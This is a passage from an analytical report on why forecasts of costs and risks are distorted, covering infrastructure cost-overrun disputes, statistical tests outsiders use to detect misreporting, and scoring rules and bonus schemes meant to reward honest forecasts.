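| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasoned that honest mistakes would make some estimates too high and others too low, whereas most of these were too low. Forecasters should also improve with experience, but the overruns showed no clear trend over 70 years. They rejected optimism bias as a main cause too, because they thought a whole profession was unlikely to stay sincerely optimistic for that long. Low estimates also suited the people who wanted the projects, such as contractors looking for work and cities competing for federal grants, and the penalties for a bad estimate were slight. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, but said that they had not provided final proof, which would require asking a large number of forecasters about their intentions.

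The argument about learning is weaker than it looks. The researchers knew the year of approval for only 111 projects, and failing to detect a trend in them doesn't establish that there was none. Honest people can also be slow to learn. The business owners whom Bloom and colleagues surveyed were slow even though they saw their results within three months. A railway planner may wait ten years for a result, and may have changed jobs by then.

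### What planners have admitted

Two sets of interviews offer more direct evidence of intent. In the United States, Martin Wachs interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had worked on public transport projects. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) retells several of their stories. In one, an elected county supervisor asked a young planner how many people would use a proposed streetcar extension, and she estimated two to three thousand a day. He told her to redo the calculation to show twelve to fifteen thousand, which he thought the project needed to win a federal grant. When she refused, he asked her superior to give the job to someone else.

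Her story shows what she privately expected. Another planner admitted that he had repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost estimates to please a local politician. After the project opened and both figures proved wrong, the politician told the press that his staff had made a mistake.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI heard similar accounts in Britain, including one from the planner quoted earlier, who found it hard to tell politicians the real costs. Consultants said clients had asked them to concentrate on benefits. One project manager thought most consultants would reject an obviously bad project but had an incentive to keep a doubtful one going.

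Some of the planners Wachs interviewed said they kept estimates low to save public money, because contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected this defence because a low estimate can lead a government to build something that isn't worth its real cost.

The interviews show that some planners deliberately misreport, but they can't show how many do or how much of the average overrun this causes. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, yet he described the abuse as nearly universal. People who worked on a failed project may also find it easier to say that a politician made them change the numbers than that they got them wrong.

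### The dispute over the 2002 study

In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, attacked the study in print and called its findings fake news. *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) quotes their objections at length. They argued that the sample was unrepresentative and that estimates made at the time of approval vary too much in detail to be a fair baseline. They also said that costs often rise because the project itself changes. They accepted that deception sometimes occurs, but said that "error or lie" was a false choice and that the study contained no evidence of intent.

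Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the original study included a caveat that its sample was probably unrepresentative. They thought the sample understated overruns, because managers of projects with large overruns have reason to withhold their figures. That is plausible, but some of the data came from auditors, who may be more likely to examine projects that have gone wrong.

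The critics had less success in disputing how common overruns are. They cited data from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, in which only 34% of 836 projects went over budget. But early cost figures were missing for 68% of the projects, and the institute assumed that none of these had an early overrun. Of 51 projects for which its researchers collected the data themselves, 65% went over budget. An earlier study by Love himself found overruns on 55 of 58 Australian projects, even though it measured them from when the contract was signed, the later baseline that he and Ahiaga-Dagbui recommended.

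Flyvbjerg and colleagues defended their baseline by saying they wanted to know whether decision-makers were well informed. The estimate a council has when it votes is the right figure for that purpose, because it is the only one the council can act on. But an early estimate is rougher than a later one and leaves more room for honest error, so this baseline is a poor one for working out why a council was misinformed.

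Changes to a project don't settle the question either. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, became more expensive when safer crossings, better pavements and new fences were added to the plan. A planner who leaves out fences because nobody has thought of them makes an honest error, but one who leaves them out knowing that the safety authority will insist on them is distorting the estimate. The final accounts will show the same added cost in both cases.

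On intent, the reply cited the interviews but now blamed overruns on "psychological and political biases with planners". In 2002, Flyvbjerg and two of his co-authors had rejected optimism as a main cause. Flyvbjerg told Forster that planners keep underestimating how complex projects are and how much they will change. That describes a mistake, so he was no longer defending the claim that overruns result mostly from lying. The two sides also argued about reference class forecasting, which bases an estimate on the outcomes of similar past projects.

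Researchers had not agreed on an answer by 2025. In a 2026 review, *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, Andalib and Mills suggest that optimism and misrepresentation matter mainly in early planning, before engineers have settled what they will build. In 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally large overruns, costs rose by about 350% on average during early planning and about 45% during the work itself. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out changes to the surrounding roads, which became a separate project that cost more than the opera house. Andalib and Mills also found that 66 of the 108 studies they read closely relied on people's opinions, usually ratings of possible causes. More studies of that kind won't reveal what planners privately expected.

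Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, examined Swedish estimates from 2004 to 2022. According to Andalib and Mills, the estimates at the last of Sweden's three approval stages were usually close to the final cost. This is consistent with both lying and error as explanations for overruns, because by then planners know more about the project and probably have less to gain from a low figure.

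### Overruns without lies or optimism

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) had already shown in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that the way governments choose projects can produce a pattern of low estimates. Both sides of that dispute still assumed that such a pattern must be caused by the planners or the projects.

Suppose a council is considering two projects that would each really cost $100 million. The planners don't know this, but their estimates are honest and correct on average. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the council builds whichever project looks cheaper. The average of the lower estimate is

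100 − 20/√π ≈ 88.7

The project still costs $100 million, so the average overrun is $11.3 million, or about 13% of the estimate. This happens without any lying or optimism, because the council tends to pick the project whose estimate was too low. The other estimate is too high by $11.3 million on average, but nobody finds out because that project never gets built.

The effect grows with the number of proposals. If the council picks the cheapest-looking of three, the average winning estimate is $83.1 million and the overrun is about 20%. The winning project costs more than its estimate unless all three estimates were too high, so it runs over 87.5% of the time. These figures are close to the 20% average for roads and the 86% frequency in the 2002 study. With ten proposals, the average overrun is 44%, about the same as for rail, but almost every winning project would run over. These matches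 depend on the assumed $20 million, so they don't establish that selection caused the real overruns.

Selection can therefore explain all the facts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues took as signs of lying. It favours projects with low estimates, which makes the errors on finished projects one-sided. This pattern can persist for decades because the planners' errors average zero across all proposals, so the planners have no bias to unlearn.

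Governments rarely choose projects on cost alone, but Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that the effect appears whenever uncertain estimates have some influence on the choice. It also grows when a government demands better value before approving a project. To see how large it might be, they took 461 proposals for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as true. They then added random errors and selected the 100 projects that appeared to offer the most benefit for their cost. Average overruns were about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% when it was 50%.

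Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50%, so selection might explain many of them. But nobody knows how large the errors are across all proposals, including those that governments reject. Overruns on finished projects, which have a standard deviation of 30% for roads and 38% for rail, give a rough idea. In the Swedish simulation, errors of that size would account for most of the average overrun on roads and perhaps half of it on rail, and tougher competition would raise both shares.

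Eliasson and Fosgerau said they had refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and accepted substantial evidence of deception. Selection can also magnify the effect of lying. If one planner honestly reports $100 million and a rival with an identical project reports $80 million, the council will build the rival's project. If this happens in every city, every finished project will run 25% over its estimate, even though half the planners are honest.

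### Evidence that could separate the explanations

More data on finished projects won't resolve the dispute, since lying, sincere optimism and selection all predict that most will run over. They make different predictions about other evidence:

| Evidence | Lying | Sincere optimism | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal estimate from the same day as the published one | Higher than published | Same as published | Same as published |
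| Estimates for all proposals, including rejected ones | Too low on average | Too low on average | Correct on average |
| Projects that must go ahead whatever they cost | Little or no overrun | Overrun | No overrun |
| Planners whose own city must pay for any overrun | Smaller overrun | Same overrun | Same overrun |
| More proposals competing for the same money | Larger overrun | Same overrun | Larger overrun |

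Internal estimates would be the most useful evidence of whether overruns come from lying or error, for the same reason that the confidential Japanese survey was useful for profit forecasts. A public inquiry with access to emails and drafts could find them for a single project, but a general answer would require them for hundreds of projects.

The true cost of a rejected project can't be known, but independent engineers could estimate the cost of every proposal by the same method. If the planners' estimates were lower than the engineers' for both approved and rejected projects, the selection of underestimated projects couldn't fully explain the overruns. This comparison wouldn't show whether the planners were lying or optimistic. Making cities pay for their own overruns might, because planners would have less reason to lie, but sincere planners may also estimate more carefully when their own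 city's money is at stake.

Existing comparisons seldom isolate one explanation. Flyvbjerg reports that 25 rail projects attracted on average 51% fewer passengers than forecast, while traffic on 183 roads was about 10% higher than forecast. American states receive most of their highway money by formula, whereas urban rail projects compete for federal grants. The forecasts were therefore more inflated where planners had more to gain from inflating them, as one would expect if planners were lying. But competition for grants also strengthens selection for projects whose forecasts are too high through honest error, so the contrast fits both explanations.

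The Norwegian projects come closer to a test, because some had promoters who didn't have to pay for them. Andalib and Mills report that about half of the 12 projects had strong local promoters, and that those who would benefit from a project without paying for it often understated its costs or overstated its benefits. Selection alone wouldn't make such misstatements depend on who paid. But the researchers chose the 12 projects for their exceptional overruns, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

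## How can an outsider detect distortion?

A regulator or investor who doubts a forecast can seldom find out what the forecaster believed. As the dispute over cost overruns shows, a record of large errors in one direction doesn't establish whether the forecaster was dishonest. An outsider needs evidence that would look different if the forecaster were honest. The amount of such evidence depends on how often results arrive and how many reports cover the same thing.

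### Comparing forecasts with results

An outsider with a long record of forecasts and results can start by checking the average error, but some distortions don't affect it. The analyst who wanted to look skilled reported 105 when she expected sales of 110, and 95 when she expected 90, so the two distortions cancelled out in the average.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed a test that would expose her. The outsider finds the straight line that best fits the past forecasts *r* and outcomes *x*:

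*x* = α + β*r* + error

If the forecasts are right on average at every forecast level, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. The analyst's line has a slope of 2 and an intercept of −100, because sales move twice as far from 100 as her forecasts do. If a manager adds $10 million to every honest forecast, the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −10. A slope below 1 means the forecasts move too much. For example, the slope is 0.5 if sales average 90 after forecasts of 80 and 110 after forecasts of 120.

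The test needs dozens of comparable forecasts, and more if their errors are related. If a company overestimates its sales in every month of a bad year, the twelve errors are closer to one mistake than to twelve independent ones. For this reason, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies the regression to monthly inflation expectations with margins of error adjusted for links between errors up to 12 months apart.

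The forecasts also have to vary, or the slope is hard to estimate. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) reports that the bank's longer-range forecasts varied less than its short-range ones, and that the line for the longer-range forecasts departed from the ideal. A central bank may gain from forecasting inflation close to its target, since people who believe the forecast may set prices and wages to match. But honest long-range forecasts also stay close to the average, because the forecaster knows less.

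Honest forecasters can fail the test too. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied it to quarterly predictions from American surveys going back to 1968. The forecasts of inflation did very badly, while those of several other variables did much better. The forecasters had tended to underestimate inflation, but it's hard to see what they would have gained by doing so on purpose.

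A forecaster may also fail the test because errors in one direction cost her more than errors in the other. Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats, with a standard deviation of 20, and each coat she runs short costs her three times as much as each coat left over. She minimizes her expected cost by planning for a number that has a 75% chance of being enough, which is about 113 if sales follow a bell curve. If she forecasts this way every season, she will overshoot by 13 on average and fail the test without having made a mistake.

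*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that even a small difference between the costs of forecasting too low and too high can make the usual tests misleading. If running short costs the manager only one and a half times as much as having a coat left over, she forecasts 105, and a hundred such forecasts would usually reveal a bias. The outsider might then conclude that she is irrational or dishonest, when she is only being careful.

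A forecaster whose errors have unequal costs may still be distorting the forecast. A manager who reports a safe quantity to order misleads nobody if all her readers know that's what the figure is, but she has distorted it if they take it for her expected sales and she gains from that. The incentive to distort may also be the reason the costs are unequal. At the drug company Scheele studied, running out of stock hurt product managers' bonuses and unsold stock did not, so a high forecast could be the best one for them and still mislead the factory.

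An outsider can use the manager's errors to estimate how costly it is for her to forecast too high or too low, with a method that *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) reviews and extends. If costs rise in proportion to the error and 75% of her forecasts turn out too high, she is behaving as if running short cost three times as much as having the same amount left over. The outsider then checks whether the share of high forecasts stays at 75% whatever she knew when she made them. If she overshoots 90% of the time after a good season and 60% after a bad one, a fixed difference in costs can't explain her errors.

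An outsider's conclusion about distortion can depend on which facts they check. Patton and Timmermann developed tests that work without knowing how the forecaster weighs different errors, but the tests require assumptions about how the outcomes behave. Outsiders also may not know how a manager arrived at a forecast. In *Evaluating the Rationality of Managers' Sales Forecasts*, de Bruijn and Franses (2011) had to approximate how one manager could have produced his pharmaceutical sales forecasts before they could judge whether the forecasts were rational.

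### How much a backtest can detect

Luck can mislead a supervisor who counts a bank's exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chance of each possible count in 250 trading days, assuming that one day's result doesn't affect the next. The table below uses those chances, and its second column converts the true coverage into an understatement of risk, assuming that profits follow a bell curve.

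| Days the reported figure really covers | Understatement of risk | Chance of four or fewer exceptions | Chance of five or more | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | None | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 12% | 43.9% | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 19% | 12.8% | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 25% | 2.7% | 97.3% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 80.5% |

If the supervisor investigates every bank with five or more exceptions, it will investigate about 11% of accurate banks each year. A bank whose figure covers only 98% of days, and so has twice as many exceptions as it should, will still escape investigation about 44% of the time.

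A higher cut-off for exceptions puts fewer accurate banks under suspicion but lets more inaccurate ones escape. With a cut-off of seven exceptions, only 1.4% of accurate banks come under suspicion, but a bank with 98% coverage escapes 76% of the time. With a cut-off of three, that bank escapes only 12% of the time, but nearly half of accurate banks come under suspicion. The Basel Committee therefore uses three zones instead of a single cut-off.

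Whether suspicion is justified also depends on how common understatement is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 banks report a figure that covers 98% of days and the other 900 report accurate figures. About 56 of the 100 and 97 of the 900 will have five or more exceptions, so nearly two thirds of the banks under suspicion will have reported accurate figures.

More data help distinguish accurate banks from inaccurate ones. Over 1,000 trading days, or four years, a cut-off of 15 exceptions would wrongly flag about 8% of accurate banks and miss about 10% of those with 98% coverage. But a bank may change its model or portfolio several times in four years, so the supervisor would be judging a mixture of models and portfolios.

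These calculations also assume that exceptions don't cluster, but in a crisis they do, so an honest bank can have ten in a few months. The count measures only whether the reported figure was too low, not whether anyone at the bank knew it.

### Disasters too rare to count

Trading produces a result every day. Many of the risks that matter most to a board or regulator have never produced one.

Suppose a company reports that its chemical plant has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and a critic thinks the chance is 1%. Ten years pass without an accident. The probability of this is

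0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0% if the company is right

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4% if the critic is right

The ten quiet years are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the company's figure as under the critic's. It would take about 254 quiet years for that ratio to reach ten. Someone who first thought the two figures equally plausible should, after ten quiet years, give the company's figure a probability of 52%.

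An accident would be stronger evidence than a safe record, since it is ten times as likely in any given year if the critic is right. But a regulator who had been 90% sure of the company's figure should still give it a probability of about 47% after an accident, and by then the disaster has happened. The space shuttle's safe record before the Challenger accident was also weak evidence. Its 24 safe flights were only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, as under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

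Combining the records of 100 similar plants would reduce the 254 years to about two and a half. This works only if the plants are similar and their accidents are unrelated. It also wouldn't reveal which plant had understated its risk.

The outsider can also check the parts of the estimate that concern more frequent events. The company might have reached 0.1% by assuming a 10% chance each year that the main cooling pump fails, and a 1% chance that the backup then fails too. A few years of maintenance records could contradict the first assumption, and repeated tests of the backup could contradict the second. But neither would reveal that a flood could disable both pumps at once, which might raise the chance of the accident far above 0.1%.

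### Using the results of similar projects

A project that happens only once gives an outsider no record to test. Reference class forecasting uses the recorded outcomes of similar past projects instead. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, traces the method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

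The method has three steps, which the consultants Ove Arup followed in 2004 when they reviewed the planned Edinburgh Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. For the tram this was a British government class of 46 rail projects.
2. Work out how often projects in the class ran over budget, and by how much. Half of the rail projects had an overrun of 40% or less, and 80% had one of 57% or less.
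3. Place the new project in that distribution. The tram's base cost was £255 million, so a budget with an even chance of being enough was £357 million, and one with an 80% chance was £400 million.

The promoter had budgeted about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for contingencies and optimism. This implied that the tram would have a smaller cost overrun than most rail projects. According to Flyvbjerg, managers should use a smaller allowance than similar projects suggest only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the managers of those projects did. Ove Arup thought the case for a smaller allowance was weak.

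An outsider can use reference class forecasting to see that an estimate is probably too low, but not why. The method approximates the best available forecast, *b*, and can't separate optimism from distortion because both contribute to the gap between *b* and the reported estimate, *r*.

The outsider also has to choose a reference class, and a promoter can argue for whichever class gives a flattering answer. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, a road with a long tunnel estimated at £100 million needs £132 million if it is classed with roads and £155 million if it is classed with bridges and tunnels. NASA's managers avoided an unfavourable comparison by arguing that a vehicle carrying people didn't belong in the same class as other rockets. New technology may have no good reference class. The British guidance gave a range of 10% to 200% for computer projects, which is too wide to expose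 much distortion.

Finished projects can also be too harsh a standard for judging a new estimate. If governments tend to approve projects whose costs were underestimated by chance, as Eliasson and Fosgerau argued, the average overrun among finished projects partly reflects that selection. Adding this average to the estimate for a proposal that hasn't yet competed for funding would then overstate its likely cost.

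A promoter who knows that the funder will add 40% can lower the base estimate to offset the increase, just as the division head padded her request when headquarters subtracted from it. Flyvbjerg accepts that cities competing for grants have no reason to use the method honestly on their own, and wants independent reviewers to use it. The reviewers would also have to check the base estimate to prevent promoters from offsetting the increase.

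### Reports that cluster beside a threshold

People sometimes gain a lot when a reported figure falls just on the right side of a threshold, such as a small profit instead of a small loss. An outsider with many reports can look for too few figures just on the wrong side and too many just on the right side, without knowing anyone's private estimate.

In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found that unusually few companies reported small losses or small falls in earnings, while unusually many reported small profits or small rises.

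Suppose 180 companies have losses between 0.5% and 1% of their market value, 100 have smaller losses, and 260 have profits of up to 0.5%. If the numbers changed smoothly, about 220 companies, halfway between 180 and 260, would have losses below 0.5%, so about 120 seem to be missing. This estimate is too high if some of the missing companies are among the 260. To reduce this problem, *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2022) fits a smooth curve to a wider range of earnings. It finds that about half of the expected small losses were missing in the United States before 1995. The excess of small profits was generally smaller than the shortage of small losses, so companies weren't simply moving from one group to the other.

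A gap at zero doesn't establish that anyone misreported. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, point out that employees may work harder to avoid a loss, and that stock exchanges may prefer to list profitable companies. They also looked at accruals, the part of earnings that managers can adjust more easily because it depends on estimates and timing instead of cash. Companies with small profits had unusually high accruals, but so did companies with small losses. If managers had used accruals to turn small losses into small profits, the companies still reporting small losses shouldn't have had unusually high accruals too.

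Durtschi and Easton (2005, 2009) raised a more basic objection, that the gap came from how researchers selected companies and divided earnings by share price or market value. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the critics had hidden the gap by using intervals of the same width for companies of all sizes. The median market value was $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of companies and nearly $2 billion in the largest, so an interval that suits one group is far too wide or too narrow for the other. After adjusting the intervals for size, Burgstahler and Chuk found a clear gap in the three larger groups and inconclusive results in the smallest.

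Burgstahler and Chuk seem to have the stronger argument, but they concede that the gap can't show which companies managed their earnings. The gap reflects real decisions, such as delaying an investment, as well as accounting choices.

An outsider can easily misread a change in the gap. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that it vanished soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on financial reporting. Chardonnens and colleagues attribute part of the disappearance to internet companies that went public around 2000 with high share prices and almost no sales. These companies' losses were tiny relative to their market value, so they filled the gap without any company becoming more honest. With them removed, the gap shrank gradually, which is poor evidence that the law caused the change.

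However, *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) found that the gap persisted in quarterly earnings, which American companies can publish without an audit. This fits the idea that audits restrain managers, though quarterly figures also depend more on estimates.

An outsider could apply the same method to reported risk by looking for clusters of figures just below a limit. Such a cluster is suspicious only if the real risk stayed above the limit, because traders may also sell positions to stay under it, which is the limit's purpose.

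### Comparing reports with one another

An outsider who can't wait for results can look for a second report of the same quantity, made to a different audience. Write *d* for the distortion *m* − *r* in each report. If a company gives investors *r*₁ and the government *r*₂, then

*r*₂ − *r*₁ = *d*₁ − *d*₂

When an outsider compares what a company tells two audiences about the same quantity, the private estimate *m* cancels out, along with any sincere optimism in it. The Japanese profit forecasts provided such a comparison. An outsider could make another if a company told its regulator that a serious leak had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year but told its insurer the chance was 1 in 200.

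An outsider can compare two of a company's reports only if both refer to the same quantity, date and point in the range of outcomes. If the insurer asked for a cautious figure and the regulator for a best guess, the company's answers may differ and both be honest. Carelessness in the less important report can also create a gap, as it may have done in Japan. If the company distorts both reports by the same amount, there is no gap. The gap measures only the difference between the two distortions, so the outsider needs other reasons to trust one of the reports.

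An outsider can also compare estimates of the same case from several reporters, such as banks that rated the same loans. A bank that gives the lowest risk estimate on one loan may know the borrower better. Distortion becomes a more likely explanation if the bank does so on hundreds of shared loans and its estimates fall further below the others' whenever it is short of capital.

Comparing several banks' risk estimates for the same loan doesn't reveal distortion when all the banks want the same answer. If every bank halves its estimate, the estimates will still agree. Loans with several lenders may also be unrepresentative, because they tend to go to large companies that outsiders can check. A bank might understate risk more on small loans that nobody else has rated.

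### Errors that follow incentives

Most of the stronger evidence so far comes from testing whether errors grow when the reporter has more to gain. Begley and colleagues did this by comparing banks' exceptions with their equity. An outsider using this method needs data on incentives as well as forecasts, and the incentives must vary.

Suppose managers with a sales bonus overestimate sales by 12%, and managers without one overestimate by 7%. The bonus may explain the difference, but the company may also give bonuses to managers of new products, whose sales are harder to predict. If the company then abolishes the bonus, and the first group's error falls to 8% while the second group's stays at 7%, the difficulty of predicting sales can't easily explain the change. The 7% overestimate common to both groups could come from optimism, or from a shared incentive that this comparison can't detect.

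The rewards for misreporting sometimes disappear. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World*, found that after a series of American accounting scandals, investors stopped rewarding companies for matching or just beating analysts' forecasts. Companies then did so less often, as one would expect if the reward had motivated them. They also relied less on accruals that raised earnings and more on guidance to analysts. An outsider watching only the accounts would have missed the shift towards guidance. The scandals probably also made managers more afraid of getting caught, so the lost reward may not fully explain the changes.

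Even a well-controlled comparison may not separate lying from motivated reasoning, because a manager who comes to believe whatever it pays him to believe will also make larger errors when the bonus is larger.

### Documents and insiders

Emails, drafts and interviews can reveal the private estimate, which no statistical method can. The most useful document is a forecast written before the published one for a colleague who needed an honest estimate. An outsider should still check whether its author later changed their mind, and whether the person who signed the report ever saw the earlier forecast.

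Internal documents mostly become public after something has gone wrong. Investigators then search for the warning that proved right, and may overlook many others that proved wrong. An organisation that expects to be investigated may also stop writing its doubts down, so the lack of an incriminating email is weak evidence of honesty.

Insiders' general opinions are less useful than their accounts of particular reports. In a survey that Burgstahler and Chuk cite, 99.4% of finance chiefs believed that at least some companies manage their earnings, a belief that would be correct even if only one company in a thousand did.

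Documented cases can also help outsiders test their statistical methods. Dechow and colleagues checked their measure of unusual accruals against 48 American enforcement actions over inflated earnings. The companies involved were more common among those with the highest accruals, so the measure detects some manipulation. But the regulator chose which companies to pursue, and the measure may work less well on companies the regulator never noticed.

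| Method | What the outsider needs | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Regression of outcomes on forecasts | Many comparable forecasts and their results | Honest bias; unequal costs of error |
| Backtest | Hundreds of results for a stated probability | Small understatements; clusters of losses; rare disasters |
| Reference class forecasting | Estimates and outcomes for similar past cases | Cause of the error; new technology; choice of class |
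| Clustering beside a threshold | Many reports and a threshold that matters to reporters | Real changes in behaviour; which reporters are responsible |
| Two reports to different audiences | The same quantity, date and point in the range | Equal distortion in both; a careless second report |
| Several reporters on one case | Many shared cases and data on each reporter's incentives | Incentives that all reporters share; differences in knowledge |
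| Errors that follow incentives | Incentives that vary for reasons unrelated to difficulty | Constant incentives; motivated reasoning |
| Documents and insiders | Access to drafts, emails or staff | Selective evidence; doubts that nobody wrote down |

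## Which rewards, penalties and audits make honest reporting pay?

Outsiders can rarely know what a forecaster believed, so some companies and regulators try to make honesty the most profitable choice. They can pay forecasters for accuracy, penalize them for errors, audit their figures, or reward colleagues who expose false ones.

### Scoring a probability

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score. If she reports a probability *r* that an event will happen, she pays a penalty of *k*(*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *k* sets the scale. If *k* is $1 million and she reports 10%, she pays $810,000 if the event happens and $10,000 if it doesn't.

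If she privately believes the probability is *p*, her expected penalty is

*k*[*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²] = *k*[*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²]

She can't change *p*(1 − *p*), and (*r* − *p*)² is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so she reports her belief.

This changes once she gains from a low figure. Suppose each unit of lower reported risk is worth *g* to her. Her expected cost becomes

*k*[*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²] + *gr*

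To find the cheapest report, set the derivative with respect to *r* to zero. This gives 2*k*(*r* − *p*) + *g* = 0, or

*r* = *p* − *g*/(2*k*)

With *p* = 10%, *k* = 1 and *g* = 0.1, she reports 5%. If the unit is $1 million, halving the reported risk gains her $5,000 and adds $2,500 to her expected penalty. She does this even though she gains only $1,000 per percentage point and could face a penalty of nearly $1 million. The increase in her expected penalty is proportional to the square of the distortion, so the first few points add very little, and even a small outside interest will move the report.

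She always reports five percentage points less than she believes, or zero if she believes the risk is 5% or less. Limiting the distortion to one point would require a *k* of $5 million. Underreporting is harder to deter when a threshold triggers action. If her employer must install safeguards when the reported risk exceeds 5%, a forecaster who believes it is 10% can avoid them by reporting 5%, at an expected cost of $2,500, and safeguards usually cost far more than that.

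Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when only a few reports are ever checked. This holds for a forecaster who cares only about her score. If she also has an outside interest, checking one report in five has the same effect as dividing *k* by five, so the distortion in the example would grow from 5 points to 25, or less if the report reaches zero first. Lehmann says forecasters who care about the resulting decision need different mechanisms.

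### Events that nobody will score

Scoring fails completely if the forecast event would also prevent the forecaster from being paid. In one of Lehmann's examples, a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. The employee can't expect any payment from a bankrupt firm, so she considers only what happens if it survives. If she believes the probability of bankruptcy is *p* and reports *r*, her expected penalty is *k*(1 − *p*)*r*², where *k* sets the size of the penalty. Reporting zero minimizes this penalty whatever she believes. Experts asked about a global catastrophe have the same incentive to report zero risk.

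Forecasts of distant events are almost as difficult to score. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a penalty due in 30 years is worth 23% of its face value today, which would increase a five-point distortion to nearly 22 points. Other forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. If a company reports that its plant is dangerous without a new valve and the regulator orders one, nobody learns how dangerous the plant would have been without it.

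The Brier score also does little to deter misreporting of very small probabilities. With *k* at $1 million, someone who believes a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance but reports 1 in 10,000 adds 81 cents to her expected penalty. A logarithmic rule would increase the expected penalty far more, but mostly through a multimillion-dollar fine in the rare event of a disaster, when the company may be unable to pay.

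One alternative is to score forecasters against each other. Under reciprocal scoring, they earn more the closer their group's median forecast comes to another group's. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, Karger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Those rewarded for matching a panel of experienced forecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the outcomes, and both were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. But the participants may have assumed the panel knew better than they did, which would have given them a reason to look for the true answer. Experts scored against their peers might leave out anything only they know, since the other forecasts probably won't reflect it. And if everyone gains from a low risk estimate, they can all report one and still match each other. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and found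 the evidence too weak to recommend them for policy or business.

### Bonuses that depend on a target

Few managers face a scoring rule, and many instead get a bonus for meeting a budget that their own forecast helped to set. Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that this rewards them for harming the company in two ways, by negotiating a low target and then by doing whatever it takes to reach it.

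Jensen describes managers at a heavy equipment maker who shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them in a warehouse near the customer. This let them book the sale in the right quarter but reduced the company's overall profit. At another manufacturer, managers announced in September that prices would rise by 10% on 2 January, which encouraged customers to order early. In November, when they saw they would still miss their targets, they reported the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Jensen thinks they were moving costs into a year whose bonus they had already lost. In years when such managers hit their targets, an outsider comparing budgets with results could mistake them for good forecasters.

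Senior managers who expect low forecasts from subordinates demand more than they think possible, so neither side states what it believes. At one company Jensen describes, bonuses depended on net income, and net income was the only figure that matched the plan over five years. Revenue and spending missed it by at least 10%.

Jensen would keep budgets but take them out of the pay formula. A manager paid 1% of profit gets the same amount whether he forecast $8 million or $10 million. Jensen believes that reforms like this could sometimes raise productivity by 50–100%, but he concedes that evidence on the cost of the existing system is limited, and most of his case rests on examples. Removing the target helps only if the manager can't use the forecast to get something else he wants.

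### Letting managers choose their own target

Jensen's scheme gives a manager no reason to lie about next year's sales, but it doesn't reward her for forecasting them carefully either. Weitzman (1976), writing about Soviet factories, and Gonik (1978), writing about sales staff, described schemes meant to reward both effort and candour. Under these schemes, the manager chooses her own target and earns most by setting a high one and reaching it.

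For example, a company might pay $20 for each unit forecast, add $10 for each unit sold beyond the forecast, and deduct $30 for each unit by which sales fall short:

| Forecast | Pay if she sells 80 | Pay if she sells 100 | Pay if she sells 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | **$1,600** | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| 100 | $1,400 | **$2,000** | $2,200 |
| 120 | $1,200 | $1,800 | **$2,400** |

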